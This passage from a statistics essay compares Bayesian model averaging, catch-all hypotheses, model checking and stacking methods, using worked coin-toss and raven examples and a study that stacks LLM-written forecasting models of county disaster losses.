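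Murray tried a standard fix from language modelling, which fills in the forecasts after rare character pairs with statistics from the single previous character. On *Alice*, the journal version's example text, this smoothed model beat both original models almost from the start, and the catching-up disappeared. It finished about 50,000 bits ahead of the switch distribution. Van Erven and colleagues had described their two models as crude and only an illustration, and Murray accepts that slow switching may be hard to avoid in subjects that researchers have explored less thoroughly than language.

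## Allowing for a model that nobody has written down

Murray improved the forecasts of *Alice* by writing down a better model. But often an analyst suspects that a better model exists and cannot say what it is. Bayes' theorem allows for this, because the sum in its denominator can include a term for "none of the above", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis.

### A prior without a likelihood

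The idea is older than BMA. In a discussion published in 1962, the statistician George Barnard objected to his colleague Leonard Savage that probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility. Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints the exchange, in which Barnard says "it is just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses". Abner Shimony, a physicist and philosopher, made the catch-all part of a theory of scientific inference in 1970. If τ is its prior probability, the denominator becomes

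p(D) = (1 − τ) × [p(M1) p(D | M1) + … + p(MK) p(D | MK)] + τ × p(D | none of them).

An analyst can form a rough opinion about τ from experience. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, reports Shimony's advice to give the listed theories fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one, because science is difficult. Shimony also advised against giving the listed theories negligible priors, because serious scientists have had real successes over the past four or five centuries. He declined to put an exact number on the catch-all.

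The last factor in the formula, the likelihood of the catch-all, is much harder to estimate. The catch-all combines every hypothesis not on the list, including those nobody has thought of. Some of these hypotheses imply that the observed data were certain, and others imply that the data were impossible. To average over them, an analyst would need to know what they are and how probable each one is. Salmon compares this to guessing the future history of science.

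The missing number, the probability of the data under the catch-all, can change the answer completely. For the twenty tosses that gave fifteen heads and then five tails, suppose the analyst gives the catch-all a prior of 1% and splits the rest equally between M1 (the fair coin) and M2 (an unknown θ). If the unlisted processes on average gave this sequence the same probability as a fair coin does, about 1 in a million, the posterior probability of the catch-all is 0.5%. If they gave it a probability of 1 in 1,000, the posterior is 83%, and if they made it certain, 99.98%. For this reason, Gelman and Shalizi warn that "none of the above" is more than a small technical correction.

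### Comparing only the theories on the list

Salmon avoids the problem by comparing the listed theories with each other. Dividing the posterior probability of M2 by that of M1 cancels the denominator, including the catch-all term. The posterior odds of M2 over M1 are 3.2 in all three versions of the coin calculation, although M2's posterior probability ranges from 0.76 to 0.0002. Salmon thinks this is enough for science because scientists choose between rival theories and rarely judge one in isolation.

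But the odds can favour one theory while both are failing, as an example from Salmon shows. In 1831 the physicist David Brewster reported on the two main theories of light, as waves and as particles. He had found that some gases block light of one precise wavelength but let through light of very slightly longer or shorter wavelengths, and neither theory had a plausible explanation. The odds between the theories could not reveal this shared failure, and Salmon writes that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong. The explanation came only with twentieth-century atomic physics.

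BMA needs more than the odds, because the weights in an averaged forecast must add up to one. If the catch-all has posterior probability c, the chance of heads on the next toss is (1 − c) × 0.673 + c × q, where q is an unknown number between 0 and 1. When c is 0.1, the chance of heads is between 0.61 and 0.71, which is still useful, but when c is 0.8 it is between 0.13 and 0.93.

How large c should be depends partly on the problem of unconceived alternatives, which the philosopher Kyle Stanford named in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. His main examples are Darwin, Galton and Weismann in their work on heredity. He concluded that today's scientists are probably in the same position, so they should not infer that a theory is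 true just because it beats every rival they know.

Stanford was writing about fundamental theories, whereas statisticians usually leave models out for more ordinary reasons. An economist who assumes that the effects of 41 variables add up can easily name alternatives, but leaves them out for lack of data or time. Stanford's argument applies more strongly to questions like precognition, where the models that overturned the result described a process that researchers had not always thought to consider.

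### A rule for adding a theory

Bayes' theorem can never raise an unlisted theory's probability above zero, so Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, propose an "open-minded Bayesianism" that can take in new theories. It includes a catch-all hypothesis whose prior and likelihood are symbols without values. The analyst usually ignores it and works with probabilities conditional on the listed theories. When someone proposes a new theory, the analyst takes its prior out of the catch-all and recalculates everything as if the theory had been on the list from the start. If the new theory's prior is p, every old prior is multiplied by 1 − p, so the odds between the old theories stay the same.

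Their example is a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a careful kitchen infects 1% of its dishes and a careless one 20%. All five tests come back positive, which has a probability of 0.01⁵ under the first hypothesis and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, under the second. If she started with even odds, she should now consider a careless kitchen more than three million times as probable as a careful one. But five positives out of five are surprising even for a careless kitchen, and it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated. Contaminated strips would be certain to test positive, so they would give no information about the food. With equal priors for all three hypotheses, contamination is now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

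She reached this conclusion without any new dishes, because the old results supported the new hypothesis as soon as she thought of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describes the same step in medicine. When doctors discover a disease, it moves out of the catch-all and becomes a separate possible cause of a patient's symptoms.

Wenmackers and Romeijn admit that an analyst should adopt their probabilities only while supposing that the true theory is on the current list. This is close to Sprenger's reading of BMA's weights, and it has the same drawback for anyone who has to act on the forecast.

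### The twenty tosses again

M1 and M2 ignore the order of the tosses, so a natural third model is one in which someone swapped the coin partway through. The swap is equally likely to fall in any of the 19 gaps between tosses, and each coin has its own θ with a uniform prior. If the swap came after toss 15, the fifteen heads have probability 1/16 and the five tails 1/6, so the whole sequence has probability 1/96. Each of the other 18 positions gives a much lower probability. The average over all 19 is the marginal likelihood, 0.00072, which is 233 times M2's.

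The table shows the effect of adding the swapped coin to the list with a prior of 1% and splitting the rest equally between M1 and M2. The last column also includes the machine that tends to repeat its previous result, with a prior probability of 1% and a uniform prior on its unknown repetition rate. The sequence has a probability of 1 in 760 under the machine model, since it contains 18 repeats and one change.

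| | M1 and M2 only | With the swapped coin | With the repeating machine too |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, fair coin | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| M2, one coin with unknown θ | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Swapped coin | not listed | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Repeating machine | not listed | not listed | 0.59 |
| Chance of heads on the next toss | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The tosses are the same in every column, and M2 remains 3.2 times as probable as M1 throughout. But M2's probability of 0.76 held only when the list had two models. The swapped coin's 0.78 likewise falls to 0.32 when one more model is added. The forecast probability of heads on the next toss also changes, from two in three to about one in six.

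One could object that nobody would have considered a swap without seeing the data, and the result does depend on the 1% prior. A prior of 0.1% would give the swapped coin a posterior probability of 0.26, and a posterior of one half requires a prior of about 1 in 360. Whether such a prior is reasonable depends on who is tossing the coin, and an analyst who has already seen the five tails is badly placed to judge.

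### New theories that fit old data too well

In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) prove that if the true theory is on the list, open-minded forecasts converge to the true probabilities, as ordinary Bayesian forecasts do, provided that the number of new theories is limited. They also prove that the forecasts can fail to converge if new theories keep arriving.

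The trouble comes from theories made to fit the record. Suppose a coin is fair and the fair-coin model has a prior of one half. After twenty tosses, someone proposes that the sequence had to come out exactly as it did, and that the next toss has a 75% chance of heads. This theory gives the old tosses a probability of 1, against 1 in 1,048,576 for the fair coin. Even with a prior of 1 in 1,000, it is now about 2,100 times as probable as the truth, and the averaged forecast jumps to nearly 75%. Later tosses will eventually discredit the theory, but by then someone can have proposed another. Halving the prior of each new theory, so that they all fit within a limited catch-all, will not end the disruption. Each further toss also halves the fair coin's likelihood, so someone only has to propose each new theory a little later.

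A prior chosen before seeing the data would prevent this. Before the first toss, there was one such tailor-made theory for each of the 1,048,576 possible sequences. Sharing a prior of 1% among all of them would leave the one that matched the observed tosses with a posterior probability below 0.5%. The swapped-coin model can reasonably be given a larger prior than any one of these theories, because someone could have described it in a sentence before the first toss.

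Sterkenburg and de Heide avoid relying on the analyst's honesty by giving a new theory no credit for old data. They set the theory's probability for the past data equal to the probability that the analyst's own forecasts gave, so the theory starts from its prior and can gain probability only from new observations. They prove that this restores convergence, as long as the priors come out of a limited reserve. In the coin example, the swapped-coin model would stay at 1% after the twenty tosses. If the next tosses were also tails, it would reach 33% after five and pass 50% only at the seventh. The food inspector would have to order more dishes, even though she already has good reason to suspect the strips. The rule suits a long series of forecasts with a steady supply of new theories, but it seems too strict for her.

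Neither rule tells anyone when to look for a new theory or where to find one. Statisticians have three practical policies for that.

### Checking a model and revising it

George Box argued in 1980 that analysts should alternate between fitting a model and criticizing it. Gelman and Shalizi follow Box and give an example in which Gelman and other researchers used surveys to study how income affects voting in the United States. Their first model let some states lean more Republican than others, but assumed that income had the same effect in each state. Graphs of the survey answers against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. The researchers let the effect vary by state, and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. When they wanted separate estimates for ethnic groups after the 2008 election, this model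 also failed, and they expanded it again.

This policy does not require a complete list of models, or even a second model. Gelman and Shalizi point out that by 1900 physicists knew from several anomalies, including one in the orbit of Mercury, that something was wrong with Newtonian physics, although no one had yet developed relativity or quantum mechanics.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, objects that the result of a check depends on which feature of the data the analyst chooses. Kruschke simulated 50 points from a curve with a few outliers and fitted a straight line with normally distributed errors. The curvature was visible, and Kruschke measured it by comparing the two end points and the two middle points with the line. The fitted model would produce a discrepancy at least as large 11.6% of the time, so the check did not reject the line. Another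 measure might well have rejected it, and an analyst who wants a particular verdict can keep trying measures. When Kruschke instead added a curvature term to the model, its estimated coefficient was 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26.

Even after the analyst has chosen a feature to check, the result depends on the kind of check. The twenty tosses contain one change from one face to the other. Once M2 is fitted, the probability it gives to at most one change in twenty new tosses is only 1.7%. Box's version of the check uses the forecasts a model makes before it is fitted to any data. The probability is then 11%, because M2's uniform prior includes coins that nearly always land the same way, and the sequence no longer looks strange.

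The usual check is also too lenient because it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies such as testing on held-out data, or calibrating the check by repeating the whole analysis on simulated datasets. Both can be impractical if each fit takes days or the observations depend on one another.

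Revising a model is also a form of search. An analyst who keeps revising until a model passes, and then reports only the last model's intervals, ignores model uncertainty, which is the practice Hoeting and colleagues criticized. Model checking can find faults that BMA misses, but it does not account for the models the analyst tried and dropped.

Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, agree with Gelman and Shalizi that the usual account is unsatisfactory because it leaves out checking and revision, but they want to do the checking within a fully Bayesian framework. According to Wenmackers and Romeijn, the paper's point is that someone can use Bayesian methods to compare models without believing that one of them is true. This is sound advice about how to read BMA's weights, but it doesn't change the weights a forecaster has to use.

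### One larger model

Kruschke's remedy of expanding the model also works for a whole list of models. For example, the analyst can fit a curve that includes the straight line as a special case, instead of averaging the two. In *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model*, a reader asks Gelman when averaging over small models could beat fitting one large model. Gelman replies that it can if the analyst has to use vague priors, because a large model with vague priors fits noise. Otherwise, Gelman thinks it makes more sense to fit the large model with an informative prior that pulls doubtful coefficients towards zero. In Gelman's view, averaging over models with and without a variable is an indirect way of pulling its coefficient towards zero. For models that are not special cases of one another, Gelman recommends building a model that connects them continuously, but admits to not usually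 doing so.

For the coin, let the chance of heads be a after a head and b after a tail, with uniform priors for both. The model reduces to M2 when a equals b, to the fair coin when both are 0.5, and to the repeating machine when a and b add up to 1. In the twenty tosses, a head followed a head 14 times out of 15, and a head followed a tail 0 times out of 4. The posterior mean is 15/17 (0.88) for a and 1/6 (0.17) for b. The last toss was a tail, so the forecast for the next one is a 17% chance of heads. This matches the average over the four models, but the analyst did not have to choose prior probabilities for models or compute marginal likelihoods.

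The larger model has limits too. It covers only the directions in which the analyst thought to expand, so it leaves out the swapped coin, because a and b never change. It also can't be used to assess how probable it is that the coin is fair, since a continuous prior gives zero probability to any exact value. That would not bother Gelman, who has little interest in which variables a model selects, but it would matter to a geneticist who asks whether two genes share a chromosome.

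Whether one large model forecasts better than a model average depends on the sample. Keeping every variable did little harm to the forecasts in the body fat data, which had only 13 variables. A model with all 41 variables, fitted to 72 countries, would depend heavily on its prior.

### A flexible stand-in for the truth

Another approach is to fit a model so flexible that it can approximate almost any distribution. Statisticians call such models nonparametric, although they have many parameters. An example is a histogram that can have any number of bars, with a prior over the number and their heights. The analyst can use this model as the belief model in an M-completed problem without believing that the data came from a histogram. The analyst then judges each simple candidate by how much log score it loses if the flexible model's forecast is right.

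Unlike BMA's weights, this comparison can show whether the best candidate fits well. For instance, with enough data from N(3.4, 1), a flexible model would come close to that distribution, and the comparison would show that even N(3, 1), the best of the eight candidates, loses 0.08 per observation.

The flexible model is useful for judging the candidates only if its forecasts are close to the truth, and getting there takes a lot of data, as it did for the two-character model of *Dorian Gray*. With 72 countries, its forecasts would mostly reflect its prior, so the analyst would be judging the candidates against a guess. With enough data, the flexible model may forecast better than all the candidates, and then the only reason to keep them is that they are easier to explain or compute.

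Liu and colleagues use a more limited stand-in to warn that a model may be false. They take a model with a parameter θ and fit a mixture of infinitely many copies of it, each with its own value of θ. They choose the mixture by how well it forecasts, with a penalty for moving far from the prior. If the model is true, the mixture should shrink towards a single value of θ as data accumulate, as the ordinary posterior does. If the model is false, the mixture usually stays spread out. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, and the data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. The ordinary posterior settles on a mean of 0, and its log score per observation is 0.81 worse than that of a mixture whose means have a variance of 3, which matches the data exactly. The two results therefore differ visibly.

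Liu and colleagues tried this on seismic tomography, which reconstructs the rock underground from the travel times of seismic waves. By plotting the two results side by side, they could distinguish a correct analysis from ones with the sensors in the wrong places. The method generates its own alternatives, which helps when building a rival model by hand would take new physics and a lot of programming. But it detects only faults that a mixture can repair. If the data in the example had a variance of 0.5, no mixture of distributions with a variance of 1 could be that narrow. The mixture would also settle on a single mean, so the method would miss the fault.

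No flexible model is wide enough to contain every possible process. Sterkenburg and de Heide trace this point to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who made it in 1963. For any method that computes a chance of heads for the next toss from the tosses so far, one can build a machine that runs the same calculation and always shows the face with the lower probability, or tails if the two are equal. The method therefore never gives the machine's next result a probability above one half. If the method had given the machine's rule any prior probability above zero, it would in time have become almost certain of each result. The method therefore did not allow for the machine's rule, although a computer could run it.

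## Choosing weights by how well the models predict together

Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined forecast perform best on data not used to fit the models. It lets an analyst who cannot write down a better model make better use of the existing candidates, and none of them has to be true. David Wolpert introduced it in 1992 for combining point predictions, such as a single figure for next year's inflation, and Leo Breiman applied it to regressions in 1996. Yao and colleagues extended it to whole predictive distributions, which made it a direct alternative to BMA.

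### Predicting each observation from the rest

The analyst takes one observation out of the data, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gives to the missing observation. Doing this for all n observations produces a table with a row for each observation and a column for each model. The analyst then looks for weights w1 to wK, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, that maximize

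(1/n) Σ ln [w1 p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M1) + … + wK p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, MK)].

Here y₋ᵢ means all the data except observation i, and the sum runs over the observations. The method leaves out each observation in turn because a flexible model can match almost any data it was fitted to. Finally, the analyst fits each model to all the data and averages the forecasts with these weights.

The weighted sum is inside the logarithm, so the formula scores the combined forecast and not the separate models. For the fair coin that gave 516 heads in 1,000 tosses, the candidates put the chance of heads at 40% and 60%. Neither has a parameter to estimate, so leaving out a toss changes nothing. If w is the weight on the 60% model, the combined forecast of heads is 0.4 + 0.2w, and the weights must maximize

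516 ln (0.4 + 0.2w) + 484 ln (0.6 − 0.2w).

The maximum occurs when the combined forecast equals the observed share of heads, 0.516, which gives w = 0.58. This forecast loses 0.0005 per toss relative to the truth, compared with 0.0204 for BMA. The stacking weight approaches 0.5 as the number of tosses grows. In the example with eight normal distributions, the stacking weight also stays divided between the two nearest candidates.

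Fitting every model n times can take days, so Yao and colleagues use a shortcut. Bayesian software usually represents a posterior by a few thousand random draws of the parameters. Weighting each draw by 1/p(yᵢ | θ) undoes the influence of observation i, so one fit can approximate all n. If an observation is unusual, a few draws can receive very large weights, so the method replaces the largest 20% of the weights with values from a smooth fitted curve. If the curve's shape parameter exceeds 0.7, the approximation may be unreliable, and the analyst should refit the model without that observation.

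### Scoring the models separately

Pseudo-BMA uses the same held-out forecasts but scores each model separately. It adds up the logarithms in the model's column of the table and makes the model's weight proportional to the exponential of that total. This is BMA's formula with a held-out score in place of the marginal likelihood. In large samples the weights are close to AIC weights, because leave-one-out scoring and AIC approximate the same quantity.

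A variant called pseudo-BMA+ accounts for the observed data being only a sample. It gives the observations random weights, recomputes the model weights, repeats this many times and averages the results. The table compares the methods on the 1,000 tosses and on the fifteen heads followed by five tails, where M1 is a fair coin and M2 has an unknown θ.

| Method | Weight on the 60% model after 516 heads in 1,000 tosses | Resulting forecast of heads | Weight on M2 after fifteen heads and five tails |
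|---|---|---|---|
| BMA | 0.999998 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Pseudo-BMA | 0.999998 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Pseudo-BMA+ | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Stacking | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

Pseudo-BMA matches BMA exactly on the 1,000 tosses because the two candidates have no parameters to estimate. Pseudo-BMA+ gives 0.84, the same as bagging the posterior. It is less overconfident than pseudo-BMA, but it still scores each model separately, so it cannot account for the models erring in opposite directions.

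### Averaging over combinations

Minka proposed applying Bayes' theorem with weighted combinations of the models as the hypotheses and a prior on the weights. The result is much like that of stacking. Monteith and colleagues developed the idea in 2011 under the name Bayesian model combination.

For the two biased coins, each hypothesis is that the chance of heads is 0.4 + 0.2w, for some w between 0 and 1. With a uniform prior on w, 516 heads in 1,000 tosses give it a posterior mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of about 0.08. The standard deviation shows how poorly the data determine the weight, whereas stacking reports only the best value. When no combination is true, Berk's theorem still applies to the enlarged list, and the posterior approaches the combination closest to the truth. Stacking with the log score approaches the same combination.

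A full mixture model estimates the weights and the models' own parameters together. Yao and colleagues tested one on an outcome that depended on three variables, with three candidate models that each used one of them. The mixture model took about 30 times as long to run as stacking or pseudo-BMA+ and forecast worse than both. The samples had only 4 to 50 observations, too few for such a complex model. Yao and colleagues would still prefer one large model that contains all the candidates, if the analyst can build it, because stacking fits the candidates separately, without sharing information between them.

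### The justification from decision theory

Merlise Clyde and Edwin Iversen gave stacking a Bayesian interpretation in 2013, which Yao and colleagues summarize. They treat the choice of weights as a decision. The best weights are those that give the combined forecast the highest expected score on a new observation, and the expectation should use the true distribution. An analyst who believes that the true model is on the list can use the BMA distribution for this, which leads back to BMA's own weights. An analyst who believes no such thing has no distribution to use. Clyde and Iversen therefore substituted the data:

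expected score on a new observation ≈ (1/n) Σ score of the combined forecast for yᵢ, made without yᵢ.

Le and Clarke proved that the difference between the two sides tends to zero as the sample grows for squared error, absolute error and the log score. Their proof assumes independent observations and some limits on how extreme the outcomes can be. In large samples, the weights that do best on the held-out data are therefore nearly the best for new data. Le and Clarke claim this only for M-complete problems, in which a true distribution exists.

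In their formal set-up, the expectation on the left averages over the listed models, which is awkward because the theorem is about problems in which none of them is true. The basic reason for using held-out scores does not depend on that expectation. If the observations are independent draws from one unchanging process, the average score of any fixed forecast approaches its expected score by the law of large numbers, whatever the process is. The method therefore assumes that new data will resemble the old, rather than that one of the models is true. This assumption is much weaker, but it can also fail.

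Stacking fails for the coin that changed after the fifteenth toss. Leave-one-out scores do not depend on the order of the tosses, so stacking gives M2 a weight of 0.85 and forecasts heads with a probability of 0.69, slightly worse than BMA's 0.67 if the coin now lands heads 20% of the time. For data that arrive in sequence, Yao recommends scoring forecasts made only from earlier observations. This lowers M2's weight to about 0.67 and improves the forecast a little, but neither candidate allows the coin to change.

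Le and Clarke also question whether the weights should add up to 1. Suppose an outcome is the sum of the effects of two unrelated variables that matter equally, and each of two regressions uses a different one. If the weights must add up to 1, stacking the point predictions gives each regression a weight of 1/2, so the combined prediction is half the size it should be. The right weights are 1 and 1. Dropping this constraint works only for point predictions, because a combination of probability distributions might not be a probability distribution unless its weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Stacking distributions therefore cannot recover the true model in this example, although it can get closer than any single candidate.

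### Experiments with regressions

Clarke compared BMA with stacking, which chooses weights by how well the models predict together, in a test with three candidate regressions. Stacking did better when the true model shared variables with more than one candidate. When the first candidate was true, stacking did worse, with an error of 0.043 compared with 0.03 for BMA, because BMA assumes that one candidate is true and stacking had to learn this from 100 observations.

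Clarke then varied the candidates and the true model in many other ways. BMA generally did better when the true model was on the list or close to it, and when the part of the true model that the candidates lacked behaved like extra noise. Stacking did better when the candidates could not imitate the missing part, such as a polynomial of much higher degree or a term that applies only over part of the range. When the list included all subsets of the available variables, BMA did better if the list could approximate the missing terms, and stacking tended to do better otherwise. Clarke warns that even a departure from the candidates too small to detect in the data may be enough to make BMA the worse choice. In these results, BMA is better when most of the error comes from noise, while stacking is better when most of it comes from the form of the models.

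Yao and colleagues' main experiment used 15 variables, all relevant, which together explained 80% of the variation in the outcome. They compared seven methods on samples of 5 to 200 observations, repeated each simulation 100 times and scored the forecasts on 200 new observations. In the first version, each of the 15 candidates used one variable, so none was the true model. Stacking of predictive distributions scored highest at almost every sample size. Pseudo-BMA+ scored higher than pseudo-BMA, which scored about the same as BMA.

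In the second version, the first candidate used variable 1, the second used variables 1 and 2, and so on up to the fifteenth, which used all 15 and was the true model. Having the true model among the candidates should have given BMA the advantage. With larger samples, almost every method put all its weight on the true model, but BMA and selection by marginal likelihood did not, and they forecast much worse than the rest.

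Yao and colleagues blame the priors. Each coefficient had a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10, while the true coefficients were all below 1. The fifteenth variable had a coefficient of about 0.11. With 200 observations, including it raises the expected log-likelihood by about 1.4, but the wide prior lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 5. BMA therefore favours a smaller, false model, and by this rough calculation would need about 800 observations to favour the true one. Leaving out such a weak variable should do little harm to the forecasts, so the calculation explains why BMA missed the true model better than it explains the size of BMA's loss. The result still counts against the view that BMA is the natural choice whenever the true model is among the candidates. Held-out scores are less sensitive to the width of the prior, because each model is fitted to nearly all the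 data before it makes a forecast.

Stacking is weakest when samples are small. It was unstable in the second version when there were very few observations. Yao and colleagues found the shortcut for held-out scores unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter. By that rule, an economist with 72 countries could trust it for regressions with up to 14 parameters, far fewer than the 41 available variables. Stacking 41 models also means choosing 40 free weights from 72 scores. As one remedy, Yao and colleagues suggest a strong prior that keeps the weights from moving too far when there is little evidence.

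### Programs written by a language model

*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* tests stacking on candidate models written by a language model instead of a statistician. The three tasks were to predict the expected annual losses of US counties from hurricanes, inland flooding and wildfires, using figures from the Federal Emergency Management Agency. For each task, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B read a description of the problem and wrote 250 statistical models as computer programs. The researchers removed duplicates and programs that did not run, fitted the rest to data from 20 counties, and tested the averaged forecasts on 10 others.

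Unlike standard stacking, their version replaces the exact held-out probabilities with lower bounds and adds a penalty for moving away from BMA's weights. The strength of the penalty depends on performance on separate validation data.

| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | BMA's score on new counties | Stacking's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759 and 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
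| Inland flooding | 1.000 | 0.588 and 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666 and 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

With data from only 20 counties, BMA put practically all its weight on one program in every task. Stacking spread the weight over two or three programs but scored almost the same. For hurricanes, stacking gave almost no weight to the program BMA had favored, and it scored slightly worse. For flooding, it gave 41% of the weight to a second program and the score stayed the same to three decimal places, which suggests that the two programs make nearly identical forecasts for the test counties.

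The researchers conclude that stacking represents the uncertainty about the models better without losing accuracy. They measured accuracy, but the claim about uncertainty is harder to accept, because more even weights are useful only if they improve some forecast or decision, and ten counties per task are too few to show whether they do. The scores for flooding and wildfire are also very low because both methods gave tiny probability densities to some of the actual losses. No choice of weights can help when every program is that wrong about the same county.

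### Weights that are not probabilities of truth

Readers can easily mistake a stacking weight for the probability that a model is true. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) show why this is wrong in *Rejoinder*, using a coin that gives ten heads in twenty tosses. Three models restrict θ, the probability of heads, to values below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, and above 0.75, each with a uniform prior over its range. If the models' prior probabilities equal the widths of their ranges, the second model has a posterior probability of 0.99 but a stacking weight of 0.

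This happens because leaving out one toss makes the remaining tosses slightly favour the opposite result. If the missing toss is a head, the rest contain nine heads and ten tails, so the second model gives heads a probability of only 0.479. It gives a missing tail the same probability. The first and third models give the missing toss probabilities of 0.221 and 0.776, or the other way round, so an equal mixture of them always gives 0.498. That is slightly better than 0.479, so stacking gives each of them a weight of 1/2 and gives no weight to the second, the only plausible one. The final forecast of heads is still fine at 0.5, the same as BMA's, but anyone who read the weights as evidence would conclude that the coin is heavily biased one way or the other.

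A better interpretation, from Yao, is that when the models' forecasts differ sharply, a model's stacking weight is approximately the share of observations that it predicts better than any other model does. For example, if the two candidates had put the chance of heads at 1% and 99%, 516 heads in 1,000 tosses would give the 99% model a weight of about 0.516, the share of heads. A model that is poor overall can therefore get weight by being the best in a few cases, and the model with the largest weight is not necessarily the best single model to choose.

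Yao and colleagues used stacking to average eight models of whether 3,020 households in Bangladesh with unsafe arsenic levels in their wells switched to a neighbour's safe well. The largest weight went to a model with flexible curves for distance and arsenic. The simplest model also received a weight of 0.09, although the flexible model contains it as a special case. At very short distances, the flexible model's predicted chance of switching fell as the distance to the safe well grew. Yao and colleagues consider this a flaw, because curves of this kind often fluctuate at the edge of the data. The fall is slightly gentler in the averaged forecast.

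### Should the weight of a true model reach 1?

Gronau and Wagenmakers had started the argument a year earlier, in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* (2018). They considered the law that all ravens are black, with a rival model in which an unknown proportion θ are black and θ has a uniform prior. Suppose that all n ravens in a sample are black. The law gave each of them a probability of 1. The rival, after seeing the other n − 1 ravens, gave each a probability of n/(n + 1). The law's lead in held-out log score is therefore

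n ln [(n + 1)/n],

which never exceeds 1 however many ravens the sample contains. The law's pseudo-BMA weight cannot pass e/(1 + e), or 0.731. The Bayes factor in its favour is n + 1, so from even odds its posterior probability is 0.990 after 100 ravens and keeps rising.

Gronau and Wagenmakers found the same ceiling of 0.731 for a fair coin that lands heads in exactly half of the tosses, and for measurements that average exactly zero when the true mean is zero under the simple model. In the raven example the ceiling also depends on the rival's prior. It can be 0.993 with a prior that expects most ravens not to be black. With another common default it is 0.622, and the weight falls toward this value, so each additional black raven makes the law look slightly less probable. They explain that holding out only one observation helps the more complex model, because that model is fitted to all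 the other observations before it predicts the one held out.

Vehtari, Simpson and two other statisticians behind the 2017 stacking paper replied in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (2018). They recommend stacking rather than pseudo-BMA, and they pointed out that stacking gives the simple model a weight of exactly 1 in the raven and coin examples at any sample size, because the simple model predicts every observation better. They also objected to the assumption that one of the models is true. Finally, they argued that the choice between the models hardly matters in these cases. In the coin example, after many tosses the flexible model's posterior for θ is concentrated very close to 0.5, so its forecasts are almost the same as the fair coin's.

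The coin example works out neatly only because heads and tails are exactly equal. In samples from a fair coin, the number of heads usually differs from half. If z is that difference in standard deviations, the stacking weight of the flexible model in a large sample is about 1 − 1/z² when z is above 1 or below −1, and zero otherwise. The flexible model therefore gets some weight in about 32% of samples, and more than half the weight in about 16%, however large the samples are. Vehtari and colleagues do not claim that stacking settles on the true model in general. The misplaced weight barely affects forecasts, but a psychologist who wants to know whether an effect is exactly zero cannot rely on stacking for the answer.

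Gronau and Wagenmakers also objected to a weight of exactly 1. After two white swans, stacking gives all the weight to the law that all swans are white, whereas BMA with a uniform prior for the rival model gives the law a probability of 0.75. Vehtari and colleagues had already acknowledged a version of this problem. If one raven in 10,000 is white, a sample of 1,000 will be entirely black about 90% of the time. Stacking then gives all the weight to the law that all ravens are black, so the combined forecast gives a white raven a probability of zero. Held-out scores can measure future performance only if the sample contains the kinds of cases that will occur later, and rare events are often missing. Vehtari and colleagues also note that cross-validation needs far more data than a correct model would to detect a small difference, because it gives up the precision gained by assuming a model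 is correct.

Gronau and Wagenmakers also argue in their rejoinder that the difference between a parameter and a model is often a matter of labelling. The three ranges for θ could be three models or one model with one parameter, and BMA gives the same answer either way, but stacking does not. They add that if false models cannot have probabilities, neither can the parameter values inside them, yet stacking uses those probabilities to make its forecasts. In their view, all such probabilities compare possibilities with one another given some background knowledge, much as in Sprenger's reading.

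I think this reply succeeds against anyone who calls model probabilities meaningless but accepts posteriors for parameters. It does not answer the practical argument for stacking. BMA's consistency gives the analyst a coherent description of belief, assuming the list of models is complete, but the coin with 516 heads showed that such a belief can still lead to a bad forecast. Gronau and Wagenmakers accept that stacking may be valuable when prediction is the main goal. Researchers in their field mostly want to know which theory is right, and neither set of weights is reliable for that when every theory on the list is wrong.

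### Weights that change with the circumstances

Yao and co-workers developed hierarchical stacking in 2021 for models that predict well only in certain conditions, as some in nuclear physics do. It replaces each weight wk with a function wk(x) of the inputs x, which are what the analyst knows before making the forecast.

Hierarchical stacking lets the weights differ between groups of data. Stacking each group separately would also do this, but a small group would have too few observations to determine its weights. Hierarchical stacking therefore puts a prior on the weights that pulls the groups towards each other, with a strength estimated from the data, so a group with few observations ends up close to the average while a group with many can keep unusual weights. If the data show no difference between groups, the result is ordinary stacking. The paper also applies the method to election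 polls, with weights that change over time.

Hierarchical stacking needs inputs that are available before the forecast is made. For the river that the ferry company and the flood engineer both forecast, the weights could shift towards the wide distribution when heavy rain is on the way. Without an input like rainfall to distinguish the days, the method can't vary the weights from one day to the next.

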